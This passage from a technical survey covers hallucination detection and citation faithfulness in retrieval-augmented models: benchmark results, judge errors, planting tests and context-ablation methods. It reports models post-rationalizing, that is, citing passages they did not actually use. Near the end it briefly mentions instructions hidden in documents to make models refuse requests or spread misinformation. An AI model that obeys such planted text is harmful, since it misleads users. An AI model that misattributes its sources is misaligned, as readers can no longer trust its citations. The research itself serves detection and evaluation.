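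| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned encoder | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned judge | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.724 |

The fine-tuned judge scores best in every column, although GPT-5.4-mini comes fairly close without any training. Probes, which read a model's internal activations, beat both encoders on all three RAGTruth tasks.

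The comparison probably understates what encoders can do. The better of its two encoders had an F1 of 0.514 on answers to questions and 0.275 on summaries. LettuceDetect-large, also an encoder, scores 0.702 and 0.597 on the same tasks, according to figures Dong and colleagues compiled. Its score on answers to questions is close to the fine-tuned judge's 0.714.

The untrained Qwen3-4B scored zero on PsiloQA because the task required it to place tags around each unsupported span, and it almost never did so usefully. It still had some ability to recognize unsupported text, since it performed well above chance on whole RAGTruth answers.

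The other PsiloQA scores are less impressive than they look. The untrained model's AUROC there was 0.5, so it gave no information about which characters were fabricated. The average precision of such a detector equals the base rate, and it was 0.513. This suggests that about half the characters in the test set are fabricated. A detector that flagged every character would then have a precision of 0.513 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of:

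2 × 0.513 × 1 / (0.513 + 1) = 0.68

All the working checkers score between 0.72 and 0.75, not far above this. A stricter measure separates them better. It is the number of characters that both the detector and the annotation mark, as a fraction of the number that either marks. The fine-tuned judge scores 0.693 on it, the better encoder 0.635 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.596.

Finding spans in RAGTruth is harder because so little of its text is fabricated. Dong and colleagues report these results, including their own model, SOPO:

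| Checker | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO, fine-tuned judge | 0.673 | 0.598 | 0.633 |
| LettuceDetect-large, encoder | 0.649 | 0.540 | 0.589 |
| o3, prompted | 0.438 | 0.632 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3-4B reasoning model, prompted | 0.418 | 0.457 | 0.436 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.307 | 0.711 | 0.429 |

GPT-5 found more of the fabricated text than SOPO did, but less than a third of what it flagged matched the annotators' marks. Some of these mismatches may reflect conventions like the rule for empty fields, or real errors that the annotators missed.

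SOPO started as the Qwen3-4B reasoning model in the fourth row. Dong and colleagues first trained it on about 5,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens attempts that earn a high reward, in this case a high span F1. When an attempt scored below 0.6, a larger model given the correct spans would often point out the first faulty step and ask a guiding question, without revealing the answer. SOPO then tried again, with a lower reward for each extra round. Reinforcement learning without these hints reached 0.602. When the hints could reveal parts of the answer, the result was 0.617, which suggests that the model learned more when it had to find the error itself.

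Training matters even more when the text is not ordinary prose. The next table gives span F1 scores from Kovács and colleagues.

| Text | Fine-tuned 2B judge | Fine-tuned small encoder | gpt-oss-120b, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.602 | 0.508 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.588 | 0.331 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.579 | 0.602 |
| Software documentation | 0.866 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.658 |

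On code, the older LettuceDetect-large scored 0.17. A prompt adapted to code raised gpt-oss-120b's score to 0.21, and the best prompted judge, Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached 0.22. These judges often flagged correct new code because it did not appear in the context. A bug fix has to contain new code, so the checker has to check whether the change follows from the request and the existing program. MiniCheck-7B, which judges whole answers, had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50 on code, the same as if it had flagged every answer.

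The fine-tuned models had an advantage because they were trained on errors inserted by the same process as those in the test. Natural errors may be harder to find. On RAGTruth, where the errors are natural, the 2B judge had a span F1 of 0.574, slightly below the 0.589 that Dong and colleagues list for LettuceDetect-large.

### Why checkers make mistakes

A judge model may pass a statement that the context does not mention because the statement matches what the model learned in training. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 missed errors from each of their four models, and this was the most common type for all four. In one example, the source mentions a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary adds the asteroid's name, Ryugu, which is correct but not supported by the source. The models tended to accept such additions.

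To test whether the models' own knowledge was responsible, the team replaced the true additions with similar false ones, such as a different British city for the location of a protest. The models then caught 88.1% of them. Some of that improvement may be due to chance, since the test began with errors the models had already missed once. But the figure is high enough to suggest that the models were partly checking whether claims were true, although the prompt asked whether the text supported them.

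In the footbridge answer, the judge is therefore more likely to pass the Channel Tunnel sentence than the invented designer. Passing a true addition may do little harm, but a judge that has learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the answer could pass a false addition in the same way. One precaution is to require the judge to quote supporting words from the context for every claim it passes, so that software can check that those words appear there.

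Judges also raise false alarms. One of the two most common types that Peisakhovsky and colleagues found in their analysis was a complaint that the summary had left something out, although the prompt told the models to check only what the summary contained. For example, a judge might object that the footbridge answer omits the 2011 repairs. Requiring the judge to quote the exact words at fault in the answer should prevent most of these complaints, because omitted material isn't there to quote.

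The other common type was a missed inference. For example, a judge might flag the claim that the bridge closed for repairs more than fifteen years after it opened, because neither passage contains that number.

Small changes to names and numbers are easy to overlook because the rest of the sentence matches the source. One passage in RAGTruth recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model's answer advised scheduling the scan between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Both numbers appear in the passage, but in a different statement, so searching for the numbers alone would not reveal the error.

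Very short errors also greatly affected the performance of the detectors that Dong and colleagues trained. SOPO averaged an F1 of 0.557 on the second-shortest group of fabricated spans, mostly short phrases with subtle logical errors, compared with 0.309 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The hints helped little on the shortest spans, such as a single wrong number or date.

The labels themselves contain errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues built their benchmark from a set of summaries that people had already annotated. They had a language model suggest further errors and reviewed the suggestions by hand. The number of confirmed errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of the 500 summaries originally marked as consistent turned out to contain at least one. They also removed 181 examples in which they could not decide whether a suggestion was an error. A detector tested on the original labels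 would have lost points for finding errors the annotators had missed. Disagreement over where a span begins and ends adds to the problem.

A checker's accuracy on one kind of text is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. LettuceDetect-large scored 0.589 on RAGTruth but only 0.17 on code, and Parchiev and colleagues caution that their detectors, trained on English, may need recalibrating for other subjects. A team that plans to use a checker on contracts or medical notes should first label a sample of those documents and measure the checker's accuracy on them.

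A checker can even score high while barely using the source. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder with an F1 of 0.97 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a widely used benchmark. Deleting the source passage from every test item lowered the score only to 0.96. Apparently, the wrong answers were implausible enough for the encoder to recognize without the passage. On summaries, removing the source lowered the score by 24%. Anyone choosing a checker can run the same test. If the score hardly changes when the passages are removed, the benchmark has not measured whether the checker compares claims with the context.

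## Checking whether a citation supports the claim and was used

A reader who sees a citation usually assumes that the source supports the claim and that the model took the claim from it. Reading the source tests only the first assumption, because finding out whether the model used the source requires an experiment on the model.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it is also correct. But support and use need different tests, so it helps to separate them and call a citation faithful whenever the model used the source, even if the source doesn't support the claim. The footbridge passages can illustrate all four combinations of support and use.

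| | The model used the cited passage | The model did not use the cited passage |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports the claim** | The model reads the opening date in passage A and cites A | The model recalls the date from its training data and cites A because A agrees |
| **The passage does not support the claim** | The model misreads passage B, writes that the bridge opened in 2011 and cites B | The model recalls the 1994 date and cites B because B mentions the bridge |

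Both cases in the right-hand column are post-rationalizations. In Wallat and colleagues' example of an incorrect citation, a model uses what it learned in training to state that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that mentions only Berlin's nightlife.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, a benchmark that measures only whether citations are correct. A model receives a question and several passages of about 100 words each, and cites passages after each sentence of its answer. An entailment model then checks whether the cited passages support the sentence. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if text P entails sentence s and 0 otherwise, and let C be all the passages that s cites, joined together.

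- The citation recall of a sentence is 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A cited passage c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In other words, c does not support the sentence alone, and the other passages support it without c.
- The citation precision of a citation is 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the cited passage is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

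The benchmark averages recall over sentences and precision over citations. Despite their names, these metrics measure the quality of an answer, not the performance of a detector.

The footbridge answer has three sentences. Passage A supports the sentence about the date and cost, passage B does not support the one about Anna Reyes, and the Channel Tunnel sentence has no citation. Citation recall is therefore 1/3. Only one of the two citations supports its sentence, so citation precision is 1/2.

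The definition of irrelevance allows for claims that need several sources. If a sentence said that the bridge closed for repairs more than fifteen years after it opened and cited both passages, both citations would score 1, because removing either would leave the sentence unsupported. But if the sentence about the date and cost cited both passages, the citation to passage B would score 0. The rule is too harsh on partial support. A third passage that confirmed only the opening date would also count as irrelevant beside passage A, although it supports half the sentence.

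On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's answers from five passages had a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5%. Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer from memory, then used software to cite the best-matching passage for each sentence, so the cited passages played no part in writing the answers. These answers contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3%, against 40.4% with passages), but citation recall fell to 26.7%. Adding citations afterwards therefore worked much less well than writing from the passages, at least with the search software of 2023.

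Neither measure accounts for how important a claim is. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer attaches several citations to the word "novel" and the book's title, but none to "three months", the only fact the user asked for. Averaging over citations would give the answer credit for the trivial ones.

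### How often deployed systems cite the wrong source

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine search and research assistants through their public websites. GPT-5 then judged whether each cited page supported the sentence that cited it. The three ordinary search engines in the study, You.com, Bing and Perplexity, scored between 40% and 68%. The other six results, from August 2025, were:

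| Product | Citations that support the sentence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% |

Small differences between products mean little, because the judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators. The paper also gives Gemini's figure as 50.3% in its results table but 40.3% in the text. Its measure is stricter than ALCE's in one respect: each source is judged alone, so the claim about the fifteen years between opening and repairs would count as two wrong citations.

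A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence of support. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with a web search tool. For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. However, the share of cited claims that the pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The test used the models through developer interfaces, so the figures do not describe the consumer products built on them. The software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some mismatches may come from the software rather than the model.

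Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

Estimates of the share of claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, that lack support from their sources differ by a factor of three. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test by the AI company Oumi on 1,609 factual questions. The summaries gave the right answer 91% of the time, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. Of the 4,876 individual claims, 67% had support. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a later study in which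 one claim in nine lacked support, compared with Oumi's one in three. Part of the difference may be because Oumi's checker saw only the fragments of each page that the citations linked to, so it would have missed any support elsewhere on the page. Google objected that Oumi's questions were not what people actually search for, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026).

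The same article describes a summary that gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in 1986. Of the three cited pages, a Facebook post did not mention the opening date, a travel blog was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page gave both years, so a reader who checked it could have found support for the wrong answer.

Results from other evaluations cover a similar range. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ran from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. In 2025, journalists working with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC rated AI assistants' answers to news questions and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers overall and in 72% of Gemini's.

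### Incorrect citations and fabricated claims

As with an invalid tag, another passage may support a claim whose citation is incorrect. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured how often this happens in open-source research systems, where several model-driven agents search, take notes and write the report. They compared sentences with everything the responsible agent had received, and sorted the errors into four types:

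- The agent's inputs do not support the sentence.
- The inputs support the sentence, but only through material that had no citation.
- The inputs support the sentence and have citations, but the agent left them out.
- The agent included some of the necessary citations but not all.

Only the first type is a fabrication. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were fabrications, and the rest were citation mistakes. A checker that treated every failed citation there as a fabrication would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. These proportions are approximate, because the automatic labels matched human labels on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

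### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a test of whether citations reflect what the model used. It relies on the idea that adding irrelevant text to the context should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words from a cited statement and adds them to the end of a passage that the statement did not cite.
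3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in the context.
4. The tester checks whether the statement now cites the altered passage.

They tried this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions were ones people had typed into Google. When they planted the words in a randomly chosen passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of answers in which the copied statement reappeared.

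Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the much smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. They then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still in the context.

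Their scoring was stricter in three ways. The prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could not add the altered passage and keep the original citation. The scorer found the new sentence closest in wording to the original and counted only that sentence's citation. It also kept answers in which the planted words did not reappear. Khan and Bhuyan found that the words came back in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, so finding them in an answer does not show that the planting had an effect.

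### The no-planting control

A raw rate also includes cases in which the model would have cited the passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran the same test without the planted words and subtracted the result:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

In their main test, the researchers planted words in a retrieved passage that they chose because the original answer did not cite it for the claim. The control rate is therefore zero by construction. Removing the words restores the original context, and the model reproduces the original answer because it always chose its most probable next token.

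Another version of the test replaces an uncited passage with one retrieved for a different question and plants the words there. The models might cite the new passage even without the planted words, so this control needed new runs. They cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

The next table gives the attributable rates from the main test for the base model and three search agents that other teams built from it.

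| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth questions | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

About one in seven of the base model's citations moved on Natural Questions and HAGRID, and one in eleven on QAMPARI. All three datasets use Wikipedia. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, perhaps because its passages come from the wider web or because its answers are longer. The base model's 95% confidence intervals exclude zero on all four datasets. On Natural Questions, the interval is 10.4% to 17.8%.

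Developers trained the three agents by reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. None showed a statistically significant improvement in its citations. R-Search did worse than the base model on every dataset, though the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 percentage points. A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited.

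The experiment could reliably detect changes of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. That made the comparison fair, but agents that choose their own sources might cite them differently.

### A rate of 79% to 90% that came from selection

In a third version of the test, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The rates were far higher when they counted any citation of that passage in the new answer.

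| Dataset | Cited anywhere, words planted | Cited anywhere, nothing planted | Difference, in points | Cited for the same claim, attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth questions | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 | 10.6% |

The researchers chose these passages because the original answer cited them, so the control rate had to be 100%. Most of the citations they counted were the original ones, still attached to the other sentence. Planting appears to reduce the rate because the altered context sometimes led the model to drop one of these citations. The first column of results therefore doesn't show that the model cites almost any passage containing its own words, though it would seem to without the control.

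The attributable rates in the last column count only citations for the claim that supplied the planted words. By this count, the effect is real but much smaller, and only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

Wallat and colleagues got their 55% by planting words in the same kind of passage. They meant to count only citations for the copied statement, which would avoid the problem, but they had no control to confirm it. Selection does not explain their 57% for uncited passages either. Even if every answer without the copied statement counted as a miss, that rate would be at least 36%, more than twice the base model's rate in the later study. The models and prompts differed, and Command R+ could attach several citations to one statement, so some of its citations may have been added to others rather than replacing them.

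### What a moved citation shows

If a citation moves to the planted words, the model chose its source at least partly by matching text, but the answer may have come from somewhere else. In the Heath Ledger case, the model could have read the answer in passage 1 both times and cited the wrong passage the second time, or it could have already known the answer.

A model can answer from memory and then cite the passage that best supports its answer, so a citation that stays in place doesn't prove faithfulness. The 14% on Natural Questions measures how often one particular lure changes the citation, and is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the model post-rationalizes in ordinary use.

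Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may have cited the altered passage for a legitimate reason. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the answer. If a tester added "opened on 12 May 1994" to passage B, which is about the same bridge, B would arguably support the opening date and citing it would be reasonable. This explanation is much weaker for a fragment about Heath Ledger at the end of a cartoon summary, but the researchers did not check a sample by hand to see how many cases were of each kind.

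### How one model decides to cite

An experiment on the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may explain these shifts. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked the model short factual questions and gave it one document with each. They instructed it to add the marker "[1]" if it used the document and to answer from its own knowledge, without a citation, if the document was irrelevant.

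The model received each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. After writing "Kampala", the model had to choose between the opening bracket of a citation and a full stop.

The researchers used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. If the copied part helps decide whether to cite, the model's preference should change. They measured that preference as the difference between the model's scores for the bracket and the full stop:

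effect = (preference after patching − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

An effect of 0 means that the copied activity made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

One important signal appeared at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but the model's activity at that word depended on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Copying this activity from one run to the other could restore or disrupt the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that early layers mark the name as a match between document and question, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether the model cites. No single component controls the outcome. Disrupting one component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but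 restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

If the model cited a document because it took the answer from that document, we would expect its representation of the answer, "Kampala", to be central to the decision to cite. The researchers found that it was not among the strongest influences. They saw effects in the late layers at that position, but a model computes its next token from the activity at the latest position, so any signal about citing has to reach it.

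Changing the strength of the components the researchers had identified also affected citations more than answers. Amplifying some by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on correctness. Weakening others by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced correctness. This suggests that answering and citing are at least partly separate processes. The researchers did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot tell how much the two overlap.

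The choice of documents also limits the conclusion about matching names. The irrelevant documents were about different subjects, so a matching name reliably indicated a relevant document. A sentence that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would have better tested whether the model checks the fact or only the name.

The finding fits the Heath Ledger case, where the planted words included the actor's name, but the two experiments used different models. One tested whether a model would cite a single document, and the other tested which of five passages it would cite. Both used small models and mostly short factual questions, so it is unclear whether the larger models behind current search assistants cite in the same way.

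### When an unfaithful citation matters

If a citation is correct, the context supports the claim, so the claim is not fabricated, whether or not the model used the source. Even if the model produced the opening date from its training, a reader who opens passage A will find the date there. The date's origin doesn't matter to someone who checks every citation carefully and only wants to detect fabrication. Agreement between the model's training and the passage would even be slight extra evidence that the date is true, unless the training data contained the same misprint.

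Unfaithful citation is a problem when it leads the checker to the wrong passage. Someone who compares the claim about Heath Ledger only with the cartoon summary will probably flag it, although passage 1 supports it. Comparing each claim with the whole context avoids this false alarm.

A superficial check can pass a fabricated claim. If a model chooses citations by matching names, the passage it cites for an invented claim will tend to contain the same names. Software that looks for shared words will then accept the citation because the names match.

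Whether the model used the cited source also matters when a team checks a sample of answers and relies on the rest. If the model answered from its training, its citations may still support its claims on familiar subjects because the sources happen to agree with what it learned. This may not hold for a new product or a revised medical guideline, where the training data is missing or out of date. The sample should therefore include documents whose content could not have been in the training data, or that the model would likely get wrong without using them.

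Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where a reader may struggle to judge whether a complex document supports a claim. Knowing that the model used the document would be somewhat reassuring, but the answer could still misstate its contents, as in the footbridge example, where the repair date becomes the opening date. The planting test is little help with an individual answer because it measures how easily citations move. Ablation is more direct because it removes a passage and measures the effect on the claim.

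## Removing the context to see which words depended on it

If the model took the footbridge's opening date from passage A, removing that passage should make the model much less likely to generate the date. This test, called ablation, mainly shows whether the model used the context. Researchers also use it to look for fabrication, assuming that invented words depend less on the documents than words taken from them.

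### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest version removes one passage at a time. The tester keeps the finished answer fixed and has the model compute the probability of a span with and without the passage:

score = ln P(span | all passages, question, answer so far) − ln P(span | passages without this one, question, answer so far)

The model computes how likely each token in the old answer was, rather than writing a new answer. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, on the assumption that the model learned nothing about the bridge in training.

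| Span | All passages | Without A | Score for A | Without B | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1994 | 0.90 | 0.0002 | 8.4 | 0.90 | 0.0 |
| £2.1 million | 0.92 | 0.001 | 6.8 | 0.92 | 0.0 |
| Anna Reyes | 0.0020 | 0.0018 | 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.3 |
| The Channel Tunnel opened the same year | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.0 |

The date is 4,500 times less likely without passage A, while the probability of the designer's name hardly changes whichever passage is removed. The Channel Tunnel sentence also has a low score because the year it builds on, 1994, is still in the answer after passage A is removed.

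Removing single sentences gives more precise results than removing whole passages, but it can change the meaning of the next sentence. If passage A had a second sentence, "It cost £2.1 million", removing the first would leave "it" without a referent. The tester needs the model's token probabilities with and without the context, and *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) points out that closed frontier models do not expose them.

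### ContextCite

Leave-one-out needs m + 1 runs for a context of m units, as *Jevidence* (2026) notes. That is 167 runs for a Wikipedia article of 166 sentences, the average length in one of the datasets that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used. Their method removes many sentences at once and works out afterwards which ones mattered:

1. Split the context into d sentences. Describe each reduced context by a list v = (v₁, …, v_d), where vⱼ is 1 if sentence j stays and 0 if it goes.
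2. Draw n such lists at random, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
3. For each list, compute the probability f(v) of the span and convert it to log-odds: g(v) = ln( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list: ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d.
5. Read each weight wⱼ as the attribution score of sentence j.

The method uses log-odds because a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, whereas the output of a linear model can. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, chooses b and the weights to minimize

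(1/2n) Σᵢ ( g(vᵢ) − ĝ(vᵢ) )² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The last term penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also keeps the number of runs low. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k × log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

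In the footbridge example, the log-odds of the date are 2.2 with passage A and −8.5 without it, whether or not passage B is present. The weight for A is therefore 10.7 before the penalty shrinks it slightly, and the weight for B is 0.

With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three other baselines on news summaries and two sets of questions, and it improved further with more runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, but the runs can be done in parallel and the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer.

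These comparisons measured how well the scores predicted the effect of removing text. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) object that such tests favour methods built to predict that effect. A high result does not show that the top-scoring sentence contains the evidence for a correct answer.

ContextCite can also help check whether an answer is supported by its context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources for each of its answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better this way than when it reread the whole context.

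Later work has mostly reduced the computation that removal requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores by reusing computation that the runs share, testing large blocks before the sentences inside them, and substituting a smaller model. AT2, which *Jevidence* describes, learns to use the model's attention to predict the effect of removal. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs guarantee a good approximation of all the leave-one-out scores at once, provided the model's behaviour is stable.

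### CORTEX

ContextCite ranks sources but does not decide which words are fabricated. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, train a detector to make that decision for each token. They assume that the answer came from a closed model, so a separate open model reads it:

1. The open model reads the question, the documents and the answer. It then reads the question and the answer without the documents.
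2. For each answer token i, software subtracts the final-layer activations of the two readings: Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents).
3. It then subtracts the influence that arrived through earlier answer tokens: cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Δhⱼ, where the sum covers the tokens before i, and αᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j.
4. A small classifier, trained on text with labelled fabrications, turns Δhᵢ and cᵢ into a score between 0 and 1.
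5. A smoothing step adjusts each score in the light of its neighbours, so that high scores form continuous spans.

The third step deals with claims that follow from earlier parts of the answer. Suppose the answer gives the dates of the bridge's opening and repairs, then says that more than fifteen years passed between them. The documents have little effect on the word "fifteen" because the dates are already in the answer. The word could look invented from Δhᵢ alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in ContextCite, which may find no source for "He is 34 years old" if the answer has just given the year of birth.

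The smoothing step uses a 0.993 probability that a token has the same label as the one before it, which favours long spans. If the surrounding tokens have raw scores of 0.1, a run of five tokens at 0.9 keeps a high score, but a single token at 0.9 drops below 0.001. A wrong year or digit in an otherwise correct sentence could therefore go undetected.

Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. HalluRAG's labels are coarser than RAGTruth's because GPT-4o labelled whole sentences. The table gives results for single tokens with Qwen3-8B as the reading model. Average precision summarizes precision across all thresholds, and a detector that guesses at random scores the base rate.

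| Detector | RAGTruth, average precision | RAGTruth, AUROC | HalluRAG, average precision | HalluRAG, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORTEX | 0.594 | 0.937 | 0.750 | 0.843 |
| RAGLens, selected features of the activations | 0.458 | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.764 |
| SAPLMA, probe on the activations | 0.418 | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.813 |
| ICR Probe, contributions of model components | 0.246 | 0.507 | 0.313 | 0.511 |
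| LLM-Check, statistics of the activations | 0.095 | 0.648 | 0.287 | 0.534 |
| NLL, improbability of each token | 0.050 | 0.469 | 0.266 | 0.493 |

CORTEX also ranked first with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B as readers. NLL did no better than chance, so a word's probability did not indicate whether it was fabricated.

Part of CORTEX's lead comes from smoothing, which could help any detector that scores tokens. Without smoothing, its average precision on RAGTruth was 0.534, still above RAGLens at 0.458. Without smoothing or the third step, it was 0.473, so comparing the two readings accounts for little of the lead. Baselines designed for whole answers also had to be adapted, and CORTEX was not compared with a fine-tuned judge, the type of checker that did best in the tests by Parchiev and colleagues.

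CORTEX scored each whole answer by the highest score among its tokens. With this method, it came first in only six of twelve comparisons across two datasets, three readers and two measures.

CORTEX removes the documents, and its classifier learns from words labeled as supported or unsupported which of the resulting changes in activations go with unsupported words. Its score therefore estimates whether the documents support a word, not just whether they affected it. It doesn't identify the passage that a claim came from.

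### Influence without support

A claim can be wrong even if its probability drops sharply when the context is removed. If the model misread passage B and dated the opening to 2011, removing passage B would make "2011" far less likely, so the false date would get a high score. ContextCite is meant to find such passages so that a reader can open the misread source and correct the mistake.

Malicious text is an extreme case of a source that strongly influences a model's output but shouldn't be trusted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to make models refuse a request or repeat misinformation, among other things. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A high score therefore shows which text to read, but someone still has to compare the claim with it.

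### Passages that repeat each other

Suppose the search returns a third passage, C, which also gives the opening date. Removing either A or C alone now changes nothing, because the date is still in the other passage. Leave-one-out therefore gives both a score of 0, the same as a passage unrelated to the date.

ContextCite works somewhat better because its random lists sometimes remove both passages. The log-odds of the date are 2.2 when at least one of A and C is present, and −8.5 when both are missing. The best linear fit gives each passage a weight of about 5.35, half of what A received alone. With more copies, each one's weight shrinks further.

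Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect in long documents such as financial reports, where a figure may appear in a chart, the text and a summary. They took facts stated more than once and hid either the location listed in the benchmark or all known locations. Across four models, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct when only the listed location was hidden. Between 41% and 56% stayed correct in that test but not when all known locations were hidden. Testing only the listed location would have wrongly suggested that these answers did not depend on the fact in the document.

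When a fact appeared in several text blocks, ContextCite gave the listed block about a third of the score it gave a block whose fact appeared only once. The scores of all the copies added up to about the score of that single block, so the method had divided the credit among them.

Yuan and colleagues found the listed evidence repeated elsewhere for 19.5% of questions in one benchmark. In another, which supplies retrieved passages and images, an unlisted item established a required fact on its own for 28% of questions. Retrieval makes such repetition more likely because it selects passages for their similarity to the same question.

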